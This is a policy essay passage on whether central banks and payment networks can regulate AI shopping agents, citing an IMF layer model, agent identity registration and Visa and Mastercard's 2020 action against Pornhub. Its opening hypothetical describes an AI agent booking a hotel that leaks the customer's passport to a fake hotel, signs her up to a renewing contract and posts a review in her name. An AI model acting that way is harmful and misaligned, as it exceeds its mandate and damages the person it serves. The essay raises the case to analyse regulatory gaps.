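The main objection to relying on central banks is that a payment rule would miss conduct that Singapore's framework covers. Suppose a customer in Lagos asks an AI agent to book a hotel within a budget of 80,000 naira. The agent sends a copy of her passport to a fake hotel, accepts a contract that renews every month, and posts an angry review in her name. If it has not yet paid, it has not broken a spending limit. NPCI's planned system would have the same problem, because it would check the payment request but not the purchase.

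The IMF note helps to explain why payment rules stop there. It divides a payment by an agent into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets the request and plans, and the same words may produce different results on different days. In the second, fixed rules check the agent's identity, the customer's permission and the limits. The third settles the payment. Payment regulators have long experience with the second and third layers, but most of an agent's bad behaviour would start in the first.

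One reply is that payments are a good place to establish who is responsible. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should mandate identity for agents, as regulators do for bank customers. If one did, the hotel agent's maker would be registered, and a court or data protection authority could use that record to find the company, even though the leaked passport had nothing to do with a payment.

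Payment networks can police behaviour outside payments by threatening to withdraw access. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing card payments on Pornhub after a newspaper column described videos of child abuse there. Within days the site removed millions of videos from uploaders it had not verified. NPCI, Safaricom or the UAE's central bank could likewise make an agent's registration depend on how its maker handles passports and contracts, and suspend a company that ignored complaints.

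That would work best against a company that needs its agents to make payments. It would do nothing about an agent that only reads a customer's email and writes reviews, because its maker has no registration to lose. It would also give payment firms a worrying amount of power, since PrivPay's business ended when Safaricom decided its model was not permitted. Kenya's central bank could already require Safaricom to offer fair terms and a right of appeal, and these protections would matter even more if payment networks judged agents' wider conduct.
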